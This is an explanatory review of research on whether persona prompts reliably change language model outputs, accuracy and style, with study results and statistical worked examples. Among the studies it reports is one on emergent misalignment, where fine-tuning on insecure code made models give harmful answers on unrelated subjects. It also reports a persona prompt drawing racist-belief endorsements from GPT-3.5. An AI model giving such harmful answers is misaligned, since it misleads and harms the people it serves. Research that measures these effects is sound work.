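# Does persona prompting reliably change how language models behave?

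## What persona prompting is and what a reliable effect would be

A persona prompt is an instruction that assigns a language model a role, identity, personality or character. It can be a single sentence, such as "You are a physicist", or a full page describing a cheerful hotel receptionist. A language model writes by repeatedly computing which words are likely to come next and picking one, and the persona prompt is part of the text it continues. The prompt does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training, so a new conversation without the prompt starts without the persona.

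Companies use persona prompts to give a product a consistent voice, and researchers use them to imitate survey respondents. Many ordinary users hope that telling a model to act as a doctor will get them better medical answers. Evidence that persona prompts work for one of these purposes is often not evidence that they work for another.

Most chat systems divide a prompt into messages by author. The company that builds an application writes the system message (OpenAI also calls it the developer message), which the end user normally never sees. The end user writes the user message. According to OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, developer messages take priority over user messages, so a persona's effect may depend on which message contains it. Researchers cannot always put the persona in the same place for every model. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo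 and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas, using the sentence "You are a" followed by the role. Only three of the models supported a system message, so the researchers put the sentence at the start of the prompt for the other four.

Personas come in four main kinds. Expert personas name an occupation or field, such as lawyer or software engineering. Demographic personas name a group, such as women, middle-class people or followers of a particular religion. Personality personas describe a temperament or manner, such as warm or blunt. Character personas name a particular figure, usually a fictional one like Sherlock Holmes, though researchers have also used real people. These kinds can overlap. "Fatima from Arabia", from Luz de Araujo and Roth's set, conveys a name, a gender and an origin, and "doctor" may suggest a way of treating people as well as medical expertise. In *When "A Helpful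 Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 112 occupations and also 50 relationships, such as mother and friend, that fit none of the four kinds very well.

### What does not count as a persona prompt

A persona prompt gives the model a role, which is different from telling it who is asking. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, call a user's self-description an inquiry persona. One of their questions is which university Jürgen Aschoff, a pioneer of research on biological rhythms, studied medicine at. The person asking may be a high school student with a science fair project or a medical historian with several books on the subject. It makes sense to word the answer differently for the two, but the university should be the same. Zheng and colleagues also tried an intermediate form, "You are talking to a fireman", which assigns a role to the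 listener. It did slightly better on factual questions than prompts like "You are a fireman", so the two forms are not interchangeable.

Researchers can also change a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model runs. If they have found the pattern that goes with a hostile tone, for example, they can add it directly. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a commercial service do not have. A persona prompt also changes the activations, as any text does, but only through its words. Success with the direct method shows that a model can produce a behaviour, but not that a sentence in the prompt would bring it out.

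### Baselines and types of model

Researchers measure the effect of a persona prompt against a no-persona baseline, which is the same model doing the same task without that prompt. Zheng and colleagues gave the model only the question. Luz de Araujo and Roth did the same, and added a control of thirty ways of saying "helpful assistant". Even when the experimenter adds no persona, the model has a default manner that its developer trained into it.

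The kind of model also matters. A base model has been trained only to continue text, using a very large body of it, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers train it further on instructions and good replies to make a chat model, which converses and answers without a long reasoning stage. A reasoning-tuned model has had additional training to work through a problem at length before it answers, often through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks the model's answers, for instance by running the code it wrote, and training rewards the correct ones.

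Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a small model on those of a large one. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made small reasoning models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on outputs of its own model, R1. Results from models like these are harder to sort by model family, meaning the models from one developer that share a line of training, because each model draws on two families.

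The model families that appear most often in this research are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. Customers use the first three through a company's servers. The other four are known mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

In the newest commercial models, whether a model acts as a chat model or a reasoning model depends partly on a setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists reasoning levels from "none" to "max" for GPT-6.1 Terra, but the larger GPT-6 Astra lacks the "none" option. Claude Fable 5.2 always has its thinking mode on, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, and how much it thinks depends on an effort setting and the question's difficulty. A persona result for such a model means little unless the researchers also report the setting.

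### What the developers advise

Anthropic's advice has changed the most. In documentation online in November 2025, Anthropic described role prompting as the most powerful way to use a system prompt and promised "enhanced accuracy" in complex work such as legal analysis. In one of its paired examples, a plain request to review a software licence gets a bland summary, while a prompt that casts the model as "the General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company" gets firm advice not to sign. But the second prompt also explains that the software is for core data infrastructure and asks for a professional opinion, so any of the three additions could have caused the difference.

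Anthropic was less enthusiastic about role prompting in a blog post from that same month, *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025). It called heavy-handed role prompting often unnecessary with modern models, and suggested asking for an analysis that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth instead of making the model a financial advisor. By November 2026 Anthropic was recommending a role as a way to focus behaviour and tone, with the one-sentence example of a coding assistant that specializes in Python. It did not promise that a role would improve accuracy, though elsewhere on the same page it did promise this for showing the model a few examples of the desired output.

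OpenAI has kept roles in its prompting advice, though mostly short ones. Its general guide starts the developer message with an "Identity" section on the assistant's purpose, style and goals, and OpenAI's *Prompting* puts role guidance in the system message and task details in the user message. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* begins with one or two sentences on the model's role, and the guide warns against using personality to make up for unclear goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, a trade-press report, described this as a comeback for an idea considered outdated. The personality section of the GPT-6 guide gives explicit writing rules, such as clear paragraphs and familiar words, and no role to assign. But for coding with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still recommends defining the agent's role and responsibilities, which is closer to a job description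 than to a character.

Google's *Use system instructions* lists a persona among the things to put in a system instruction. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*, online in early 2026, warned that the model would sometimes ignore other instructions to keep to its persona, so the concern there is that the persona has too strong an effect. Google's sample prompt makes the model a data extractor and forbids it to explain anything, and a user who later needs an explanation might not get one.

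The companies now recommend roles mainly for voice and focus. They give no measurements with and without the role in these passages, so their advice is best read as the experience of people who know their own models well.

### Five meanings of "reliable"

A persona effect might be reliable in the sense that it is larger than the effect of rewording the prompt. Models react to differences in wording that shouldn't matter. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example of "How do I bake a pie?" and "Suggest a recipe for a pie", which mean much the same but often get different responses. If "You are a chemist" changes the results no more than rephrasing "You are a helpful assistant" would, there is no reason to attribute the change to the chemist persona.

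For someone who wants a particular result, the direction of the effect matters as well as its size, and the right direction depends on the purpose. A novelist wants high adherence, the degree to which the output matches the assigned persona. A student who asks for a physicist wants more correct answers. The owner of a customer-service bot may want adherence in tone but also accuracy stability, meaning that correctness changes little when the persona changes, so for that owner it is a success if the persona has no effect on accuracy.

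Repeatability is another part of reliability, and it means how consistently the same persona and question produce the same answer. Answers can vary because models usually choose words partly by chance. In Google's illustration, after "The dog jumped over the" a model might give "fence" a probability of 0.77 and "ledge" 0.12, and the software then picks a word at random, weighted by these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero the software always picks the most likely word, although Google notes that a little variation can remain. Luz de Araujo and Roth always used the most likely word, which is a sensible way to isolate the persona's effect but doesn't show how much answers vary in ordinary use. Ordinary use now usually involves chance, since Google urged developers to leave Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 and GPT-6 Astra does not accept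 a temperature setting at all. Google therefore advises running an evaluation several times with the same configuration and distrusting small samples.

An effect may be large, welcome and repeatable in one model and absent in another. Someone who reads about a result for Llama and wants to use it with Claude needs the effect to be reliable across models. OpenAI warns that even different snapshots of models within one family can produce different results, and tells developers to pin their applications to a fixed version.

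Finally, the effect may not last through a conversation. OpenAI's "instructions" parameter applies only to the current request, so an application that sends the persona only once loses it by the next turn. A harder problem is that replies can drift away from the persona even while it remains in the text. Anthropic's *Keep Claude in character* advises developers to list common scenarios with the expected responses, which suggests that assigning a role is not always enough.

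### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose a team gives one model 1,000 physics questions, each asked once in a fresh conversation. Without a persona, the model gets 70% right. It scores between 69% and 71% across ten rewordings of a neutral prompt, and between 64% and 73% across twenty personas.

These numbers support the claim that, for this model and this test, the choice of persona moved accuracy more than rewording did, since accuracy varied by nine points across personas and two across rewordings. Twenty scores tend to spread wider than ten by chance, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the expected widening is only about a fifth, which would turn two points into roughly 2.4.

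These results do not support the claim that personas improve accuracy. The worst persona lowers accuracy by six points and the best raises it by three, but the other eighteen could fall anywhere between. The two extremes also do not show whether the effect goes in the intended direction. If "poet" scored 73% and "physicist" 64%, the effect would be large but opposite to the one intended.

The persona at 73% got 30 more answers right than the baseline, but the team noticed it because it scored highest of twenty, and one persona would have scored highest even if none had any effect. Whether luck explains the gain depends largely on how many answers changed. If 60 answers changed from wrong to right and 30 from right to wrong, the net gain of 30 is 30/√90 ≈ 3.2 times the size of a typical chance fluctuation, and luck is a poor explanation even with twenty tries. If 215 changed from wrong to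 right and 185 from right to wrong, the net gain is still 30, but the ratio is 30/√400 = 1.5, which the best of twenty useless personas would match more often than not. In either case, the team should test the winner again on new questions.

A persona that scores exactly 70% may have changed nothing, or it may have corrected 100 answers and spoiled 100 others, so an unchanged score is weak evidence that the persona did nothing. A single run on one model, with one question at a time, doesn't show whether an effect would repeat, appear in other models, or last through a long conversation.

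Researchers have drawn three conclusions from real results like these. One is that personas reliably change what models say, by more than rewording the prompt does and often in the direction the prompt describes. Another is that personas do not reliably make models more accurate, whatever they do to style and opinion. The third is that neither claim holds in general, because the effect depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model.

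## The case that personas reliably change what models say

The strongest version of this position is that personas change the output more than chance or rewording does in every model family researchers have tested, whether or not the output improves.

### Personas against rewordings

In 2024, Luz de Araujo and Roth ran an early broad test on seven models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two models from Mistral AI, two sizes of Google's Gemma, and Zephyr, which is based on a Mistral model. To show the effect of wording alone, they included thirty "helpful assistant" controls, such as "supportive aide" and "useful helper". GPT-4 wrote 29 of them. The models gave about 90 million answers to questions covering general knowledge, popular misconceptions, social stereotypes, personal attitudes and the offensiveness of tweets.

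Answers varied more across the personas than across the controls in every model and question set, and the controls mostly stayed close to the no-persona baseline. The largest gap between best and worst personas was on a test of popular misconceptions, where GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 percentage points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology". GPT-4 had the smallest gap, at 4.58 points.

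The gap between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of prompts, so comparing 162 personas with only thirty controls this way favours the personas. But on the attitude questions the researchers also compared variances, which do not grow with the number of prompts, and the personas still varied more in every case. The controls also differed in more than wording. "Dependable underling" and "competent second-in-command" suggest rather different people, which should have widened the controls' spread and made it harder for the personas to exceed it.

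The size of the spread matters more here than statistical significance. Luz de Araujo and Roth measured seven attitudes in seven models. The personas produced significant differences in 44 of the 49 combinations, but the supposedly equivalent controls also did so in 35. A significant effect found by testing only the personas would therefore show very little.

The effects often went in the direction the persona's description would suggest. In all seven models, "man" scored higher on traditionalism than the other gender personas. The fascist persona averaged 1.93 out of 5 on altruism, while the next lowest ideology averaged 3.44. The personas could not make the models express every view, though. Most scored around 3 or less on racist beliefs, and the exceptions included GPT-3.5 as Benito Mussolini, at 4.61.

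On the broad knowledge test, however, the no-persona baseline ranked highest for accuracy on average among all 193 prompts. But the "psychologist" persona ranked first on psychology questions, where the baseline came third.

Gemma's refusal rates fit the position badly. Its 7-billion-parameter version refused to answer 28.73% of the time as a "black person" but 3.00% of the time as an "african american person", although the two terms are close in meaning, at least in the United States. Changing the persona can therefore matter more than rewording it overall, while the effect of a particular persona still depends on its wording. More encouragingly, the newer *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that paraphrasing personas barely changed the average distance between them in two Qwen models. It also found that differences between personas did not match the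 disagreements between the corresponding groups of people, so a stable effect need not be a realistic one.

### A hundred personas and thirty moral questions

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested 15 models from a wider range of families (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Grok). They used 100 personas, each a short description like "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". In each role, the model answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people value care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For one question, the model rated from 0 to 5 how much it agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority. The researchers asked every question ten times per persona, for a total of 30,000 requests per model,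 and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation.

Some personas changed the models' answers substantially. The models gave loyalty an average rating of 2.53 without a persona and 4.74 when playing a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray. Their average rating for authority rose from 2.55 to 4.58 when they played a traditionalist who thinks Christmas belongs only in December, and fell to 1.64 when they played a skeptical statistician. The researchers chose these personas because their effects were large, so the personas are not typical, but the directions of the effects make sense and the 15 models largely agreed on them.

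Costa and colleagues used two measures to summarize all the answers. For each persona and question, they calculated the mean of the ten ratings, μ, and their standard deviation, σ.

Susceptibility, S, is the spread between personas. For one question, let m be the average of the 100 persona means. The spread on that question is

τ = √[((μ₁ − m)² + … + (μ₁₀₀ − m)²) / 100]

and S is the average of τ over the 30 questions.

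What the researchers call robustness, R, is repeatability. If σ̄ is the average of σ over all 3,000 pairs of persona and question, then

R = 1/σ̄

so a model that always repeats itself exactly has an infinite R.

Suppose a model answers one question with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 5 as a football fan, and 1, 1, 1 and 2 as a statistician. The means are 4.25 and 1.25, each 1.5 away from their midpoint, so S = 1.5. Each set of ratings has a standard deviation of 0.5, so R = 1/0.5 = 2.

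These are the real values for seven of the 15 models:

| Model | Spread between personas (S) | Repeatability (R) | Average spread on repeating (1/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.043 | 9.96 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.821 | 14.48 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.773 | 3.31 | 0.302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.751 | 107.70 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.698 | 3.27 | 0.306 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.667 | 4.59 | 0.218 |
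| GPT-4o Mini | 0.663 | 12.86 | 0.078 |

The most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least susceptible one. The paper names Llama 4 Scout as the least susceptible in some places and GPT-4o Mini in another, but the two are effectively tied, since their scores differ by 0.004 and each has a standard error of about 0.03 or 0.04.

The models differ about 33-fold in how consistently they repeat their ratings. If nine ratings out of ten agree and the tenth is one point off, their standard deviation is about 0.32. DeepSeek V3's average standard deviation is equivalent to this happening for nearly every pair of persona and question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's is equivalent to it happening for about one pair in 34, with identical ratings for every other pair. Claude's susceptibility to personas is in the middle of the range, so its consistency does not come from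 ignoring them. Across the 15 models, repeatability and susceptibility are almost uncorrelated.

S and 1/R are both in points on the same scale, so dividing S by 1/R compares the effect of changing the persona with the effect of asking again. The ratio is above 2 in all 15 models, across all six families, so personas moved the ratings more than repetition did. The lowest ratio is about 2.3, in DeepSeek V3, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a ratio of about 81.

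Unlike the earlier comparison, this one measures personas against repetition, because Costa and colleagues repeated identical prompts instead of rewording them. They also used a low temperature. In the OpenAI models, where they could calculate the effect of other temperatures, repeatability fell quickly as temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less. The ratios would therefore be smaller at the higher temperatures of ordinary use. The two studies cover many model families, but GPT is the only one in which personas have had a larger effect than both rewording and repetition. For Claude, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok, these studies compare personas only with repetition.

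### Which stage of training is responsible

Model family accounts for 96% of the variation in repeatability (measured on a logarithmic scale) and 54% of the variation in susceptibility. Sorting the 15 models into six groups at random would account for about 36% of the variation in susceptibility on average, and the researchers could not distinguish their result from chance. They describe this as no family dependence, but with so few models, it would be safer to say that they did not detect any.

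Costa and colleagues concluded that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to continue text, because developers all use similar text. They attributed repeatability to post-training, everything the developer does afterwards. But models in a family tend to share both stages, so a strong family effect could come from either. Similar susceptibility across families could also mean that different companies' post-training has similar results.

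A better test keeps the pre-training fixed and changes the training that follows. Earlier research had found that training on insecure computer code can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, two of the same researchers, Costa and Vicente (2026), took two GPT and two Qwen models and trained one copy of each on secure code and another on insecure code. They then repeated the moral questionnaire with the same 100 personas.

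Repeatability fell by 60% on average after training on the secure code, and by 75% after training on the insecure code. This supports the claim that post-training strongly influences repeatability, but it does not explain why Claude's is so high. Costa and colleagues suggested that the reason may be Anthropic's practice of having a model criticize its own answers against written principles. They did not test this, and the later study included no Claude model.

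Susceptibility also changed, rising by 37% to 112% after training on insecure code. The average rise of 70% was larger than the difference between the most and least susceptible of the original 15 models, so pre-training does not permanently set a model's susceptibility. But much of the rise came from the models giving more extreme answers, which moved the personas further apart without necessarily portraying them better. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its ratings before this training and 73% after it.

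Harmless training seems to affect susceptibility much less. When Costa and Vicente gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire instead, training on secure code changed its susceptibility by 1% but still reduced its repeatability by 57%. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small open-weight models before and after post-training. Persona effects mostly kept their direction, but their average size changed to between 0.76 and 4.96 times the original. These results suggest that pre-training largely sets the direction of a persona's effect and that post-training can change its size.

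### Judging particular disputes

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how personas affect whom models blame in specific disputes, rather than whether models agree with general values such as loyalty. The researchers used 131 real disputes that people had described on a Reddit forum, choosing ones on which human readers disagreed. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B personas from a set of 500, each of which combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The model then rated who was to blame on a scale from 1 (the person telling the story) to 5 (the others involved).

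Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the storyteller most and libertarian-left personas least. Age, gender and country made smaller differences, and social class made no significant difference in GPT-4o. The patterns were similar in GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, but Qwen3 more often blamed the other people in the story.

Liu and colleagues also ran the models without a persona. GPT-4o then averaged 2.86, higher than with any group of personas, so adding a persona made it blame the storyteller more. Adding a persona had the opposite effect in Llama and Qwen3, even though the differences between personas were broadly similar in GPT-4o and Llama. Comparing personas with each other therefore isn't enough to tell whether a persona will make a model harsher; that requires a comparison with no persona.

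The largest shift came when Liu and colleagues told the models to imagine being one of the people in the dispute. GPT-4o averaged 3.30 as the storyteller and 1.82 as the opponent, while Llama averaged 3.83 and 2.28. These differences are several times larger than the effect of swapping the order of the two options, which moved GPT-4o by 0.13 points and Llama by 0.34. However, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two personas in Llama would be hard to distinguish from an effect of option order.

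### How one word reaches the answer

All this evidence compares a model's inputs with its outputs. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced what happens inside the model. They gave small Llama and Qwen models multiple-choice knowledge questions with a persona like "good student" or "Asian student", changing only one word of the prompt between personas.

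They used activation patching, which transplants part of one run into another. They started with questions that the model got right under one persona and wrong under another. They then reran the prompt with the second persona, but replaced one component's output with its output under the first. If this increased the model's preference for the correct answer, that component contributed to the persona's effect.

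Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the information at each word separately. In the smallest Llama model (one billion parameters), transplants had the most effect in the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 3 and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11. In layer 1's feed-forward part, replacing the output at the persona word alone had almost as much effect as replacing it at every word. Poonia and Jain concluded that the early layers compute what the persona word means, and the middle layers carry that meaning to the position where the model produces its answer.

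Transplants between "good student" and "sharp student" had noticeably less effect than those between most other pairs, which supports the idea that the model responds to the meaning of the words and not just their spelling. Results for the three-billion-parameter Llama were similar, while in the Qwen model two further components also mattered.

The study identifies a mechanism inside the model by which a persona can change an answer, but the average effect was tiny. The probability of the correct answer was only 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point, lower with negative personas, such as "bad student", than with positive ones. Racial personas showed no consistent pattern. The transplants look more dramatic because the researchers used only questions on which the persona had already changed the result. Much larger models may also handle personas differently.

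### Whether questionnaire answers count

One objection is that choosing a number on a questionnaire is weak evidence about behaviour. If a prompt describes a devoted football fan, it is easy to infer that the fan would value loyalty. *More Than Just Style* (2026) shows how easily prompts can produce such shifts. In the three models with complete results, a prompt favouring feeling over thinking raised the share of "feeling" answers to between 87% and 96%, and the opposite prompt cut it to between 2% and 9%. The researchers treated this only as a check that the prompt had worked, and used practical situations to study behaviour.

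*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a test designed for people needs new evidence that it is reliable and valid for models before anyone interprets a model's score. The study therefore paired the moral questionnaire with requests for advice, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager.

This objection rules out some conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's high susceptibility does not show that it would give different advice in different roles, and a model's description of itself can differ from what it does when it has tools and a task. But the claim here is only about what models say, which includes the ratings they give. The objection would be much more damaging if persona effects disappeared outside questionnaires, but they mostly persist.

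In six of the seven models Luz de Araujo and Roth tested, the link between a persona's attitudes and its ratings of offensive tweets resembled the pattern in people more than it would have with random attitudes. The resemblance was crude. People who endorsed racist beliefs tended to find tweets attacking black people less offensive and tweets written in African-American English more offensive, but most of the models' personas did not make that distinction.

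Liu and colleagues had pairs of personas debate disputes on which they disagreed. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. Libertarian-left personas appealed more to emotion, and authoritarian ones more to authority. A language model judged these appeals, so the finding about them is less certain than a count of agreements, but the personas still made a difference in free-text debates.

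The evidence on speaking style is more mixed. In *Back in Style*, Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) had models play customers contacting a service desk. They wrote two versions of each of eight personas. One used ordinary labels, such as "hesitant" and "apologetic" for an anxious customer, along with example phrases. The other set levels for features of speech, such as a high rate of hedging, and added rules about what the model must and must not do.

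The adherence score measures whether, for example, the customers who were supposed to hedge most did. A score of 1 means the order across personas matched the instructions perfectly, and 0 means no relationship. With the detailed version, adherence rose from 0.15 to 0.57 in GPT-5 mini, from 0.24 to 0.63 in Claude Opus 5, and by smaller amounts in the other GPT and Claude models. In the Gemini and Gemma models, it stayed within 0.1 of zero under both versions.

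This result is the clearest exception to the claim about every family, and it is surprising because an earlier Gemini model was the most susceptible on moral questions. Personas might strongly affect a model family's opinions but barely change its style. However, a fault in how the persona reached Google's models could produce the same result, so it needs to be replicated elsewhere. The study was a pilot, with five conversations per persona for each service desk and version.

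Konnelly and colleagues compared personas written as labels alone with more detailed ones, but they included no baseline without a persona, so they could not measure the effect of having one. Their results also suggest that labels alone, the usual kind of persona prompt, do little for style, because software that compared writing styles could barely tell most models' personas apart. The detailed prompts helped in the GPT and Claude models but sometimes produced caricatures, such as a customer who began sentence after sentence with "um".

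In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on longer tasks with and without a persona, keeping everything else the same. They based the tasks on real users' role-play conversations. The personas gave answers more expert depth, even after the researchers adjusted for length. They also lowered strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 points in every model and led to more unsupported details about the real world. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) also found consistent effects across model families, but in its tests personas improved instruction-following. The two studies disagree about the direction of one of the most important effects, but both support the view that personas change what models say.

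## The case that personas do not reliably make models more accurate

The second position concerns questions with correct answers, in fields such as science, law and mathematics. People who hold it argue that a user who types "You are a physicist" cannot count on more accurate answers to physics questions, though they accept that a persona may help on some questions or even on a whole test.

### 162 roles and one knowledge test

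The best-known evidence for this position comes from a paper that first argued nearly the opposite. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested three open-weight models, Flan-T5, Llama 2 and OPT, and reported that naming a role raised accuracy by at least 20% compared with asking the question alone. Accuracy rose for every category of role, including relatives and romantic partners, so expertise is very unlikely to have been the cause. Perhaps those models did badly when given only a question, and almost any opening sentence helped.

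The researchers revised the paper in 2024, keeping Flan-T5 but replacing the other two models with Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They tested 162 roles on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of school, university and professional knowledge. Each role appeared in four wordings, such as "You are a lawyer" and "Imagine you are talking to a lawyer". This time no role did significantly better than the no-persona baseline, and some seemed to do worse.

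Matching the role to the subject made little difference. Models given a role from the question's own field scored 0.4 percentage points higher than models given other roles, or about four more correct answers per thousand questions. The difference was statistically significant only because there were so many answers to compare.

The researchers also worked out what would happen if someone could choose the best role for each question separately. Accuracy then rose significantly. But they picked these roles after seeing which ones had answered correctly, and with 162 attempts that is an enormous advantage. Suppose a model nearly always gets a certain question wrong, and each role gives it an independent 2% chance of hitting on the right option. The chance that at least one role succeeds is

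1 − 0.98¹⁶² ≈ 0.96

so this would almost always count as a question that the right persona can solve. Real answers under different roles are much less independent than this, but the calculation shows why the best-role score is a ceiling that nobody should expect to reach.

To get any of that gain in practice, someone has to pick the role in advance. The researchers tried several ways to pick it, using the largest model from each family. One method chose the role worded most like the question. Another identified the question's subject and used the role that had done best on that subject before. A third trained a small language model to predict the best role. Most of these methods barely beat a role drawn at random, and in Qwen2.5 they did worse. The researchers compared the methods on only about 480 questions, so they could easily have missed an advantage of one or two points, though not a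 large one.

The study's main weakness is that its prompts told the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to reply with only the option number. A human physicist does well on a hard problem by choosing a method and working through it, and this format left the models no room to do that. The result is therefore strong evidence about immediate recall but weaker evidence about problems that take several steps.

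### Three tests of what a persona should do

A later study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), included problems of that kind. It first reviewed 21 papers that had used personas to improve performance. Fifteen had tested only OpenAI models, and some had no baseline without a persona. It then tested nine open-weight chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in total on academic subjects, popular misconceptions, logic puzzles and mathematics. The models could write out their solutions to many of the mathematics problems.

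The study asks what a persona ought to do and then measures whether it does. Let M(p, T) be a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) its accuracy with no persona. The expertise advantage of a persona is

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

An expert in the task's field should score zero or more on this test, because expertise should at least do no harm.

The robustness test uses details that have nothing to do with the task. The researchers gave the models one of twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. For each set of irrelevant personas,

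Rob(T) = the lowest value of Adv(p, T) in the set

and this should be zero. Robustness in this sense is a kind of accuracy stability, whereas Costa and colleagues used the same word for repeatability.

Fidelity concerns details that should matter, such as a persona's level of education. The researchers put the personas in the order they expected and compared it with the order of the actual scores, using a statistic called Kendall's τ. If C pairs of personas are in the expected order and D pairs are reversed, and no scores are tied, then

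τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

This is 1 if the scores follow the expected order perfectly and −1 if they reverse it.

In an invented example, a model solves 70% of a set of problems with no persona and 72% as "an expert in math", so its expertise advantage is +2 points. It solves 71% when its name is Alexander, 70% as Isabelle and 66% as Victor. Its robustness is −4 points, entirely because of Victor, although the three names lower its accuracy by only 1 point on average. With a primary, high school, college and graduate education, it solves 64%, 68%, 71% and 70%, respectively. Five of the six pairs are in the expected order and only college and graduate are reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

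Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. This is weak evidence that personas help, because a persona with no effect would meet the same standard on nearly every task. The result also depends on how many questions a task has. A five-point drop could count as "no significant difference" on the 200 logic puzzles, but not on the 1,351 mathematics questions from one of the academic tests.

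Expert personas can lower accuracy in one model and raise it in another. Personas of experts with a very narrow speciality significantly lowered Gemma 2 27B's accuracy in six of 27 tasks (22%) and raised it in only three. If these personas had no real effect, we would expect a significant drop by chance in about one task at most. In Llama 3.1 70B, one type of expert persona improved accuracy in 37% of tasks and never significantly reduced it. Both results are too large to be due to chance.

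Relevant details in a persona made only small differences to accuracy. Each step up in education raised it by 0.7 percentage points on average, and each step towards a narrower speciality raised it by 0.8 points. Moving from an unrelated field to a related one, or from a related field to the right one, added only 0.2 points. An expert in the right field therefore beat an expert in an unrelated field by about 0.4 points, the same small advantage that Zheng and colleagues found for matching roles. Because personas with less education were less accurate, a teacher who gives a model the persona of a primary school pupil to get simpler language may also get a few more wrong answers.

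### How much the worst-case score exaggerates

Names and favourite colours in personas lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Depending on the model, the worst name or colour significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, usually lowering it.

But the study did not score names and experts in the same way. An expertise score comes from a single kind of expert, while a robustness score comes from the worst of twelve names or six colours. Some of the apparent harm would exist even if names did nothing. At the 5% significance level the researchers used, a harmless name has about a 2.5% chance of falling significantly below the baseline by luck (the other 2.5% is for rising above it). If the names are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

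1 − 0.975¹² ≈ 0.26 for twelve names

1 − 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.14 for six colours

The researchers do not describe any correction for this. Chance alone could therefore produce a "harmful" name in about seven of the 27 tasks and a "harmful" colour in about four. These figures are rough because all the comparisons for a task share the same baseline and questions. Still, the lowest rate in the study, 14% for colours in Qwen2.5 3B, is no higher than chance would produce. The highest rate was 59%, for names in Llama 3.1 8B and for colours in Llama 3.1 70B. That is more than twice the rate chance would produce for names and about four times the rate it would produce for colours.

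Taking the worst score also exaggerates the size of the loss. The lowest of twelve random scores is on average about 1.6 standard deviations below their mean. If the names' scores varied around the baseline with a standard deviation of one point, the robustness score would average about −1.6 points, even though a typical name did not lower accuracy.

This does not fully account for the drop of almost 30 points. That drop was the largest among 4,374 combinations of model, task and persona, so some large drops were bound to appear by chance. But even if every task had only 200 questions, as the shortest one did, the largest drop expected from chance would be about 18 points. The researchers' regression, which used all the names and colours instead of just the worst ones, also showed a significant average loss. Irrelevant details therefore do reduce accuracy, though the worst-case scores exaggerate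 how much and how often.

The reason is less clear. The researchers used software that searched each reply for an answer in a set format. If a name led a model to add small talk before its answer or lay the answer out differently, the software may have marked a correct answer as wrong. That would still be a problem for a company whose own software reads the replies, but it would not mean the model had become worse at mathematics. Some of the damage might also come from adding any sentence at all, because the study did not test a meaningless sentence as a control. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant details did not help overall, although it did help the two largest.

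### Experts written for each question

Defenders of expert personas can reply that "You are an expert in math" is a poor test. A problem may require knowledge of a narrow area of mathematics, and a broad label adds almost nothing to what the model can already infer from the question.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some support for this. Besides testing fixed labels, they had Gemma 2 27B write three expert personas for each question, from broad to narrow. The examples they gave it for a question about what elephants think of humans were experts in biology, zoology and elephants. Across all the models and tasks, the two narrower types raised accuracy significantly. The broad experts and the fixed labels also had positive effects, but not significant ones.

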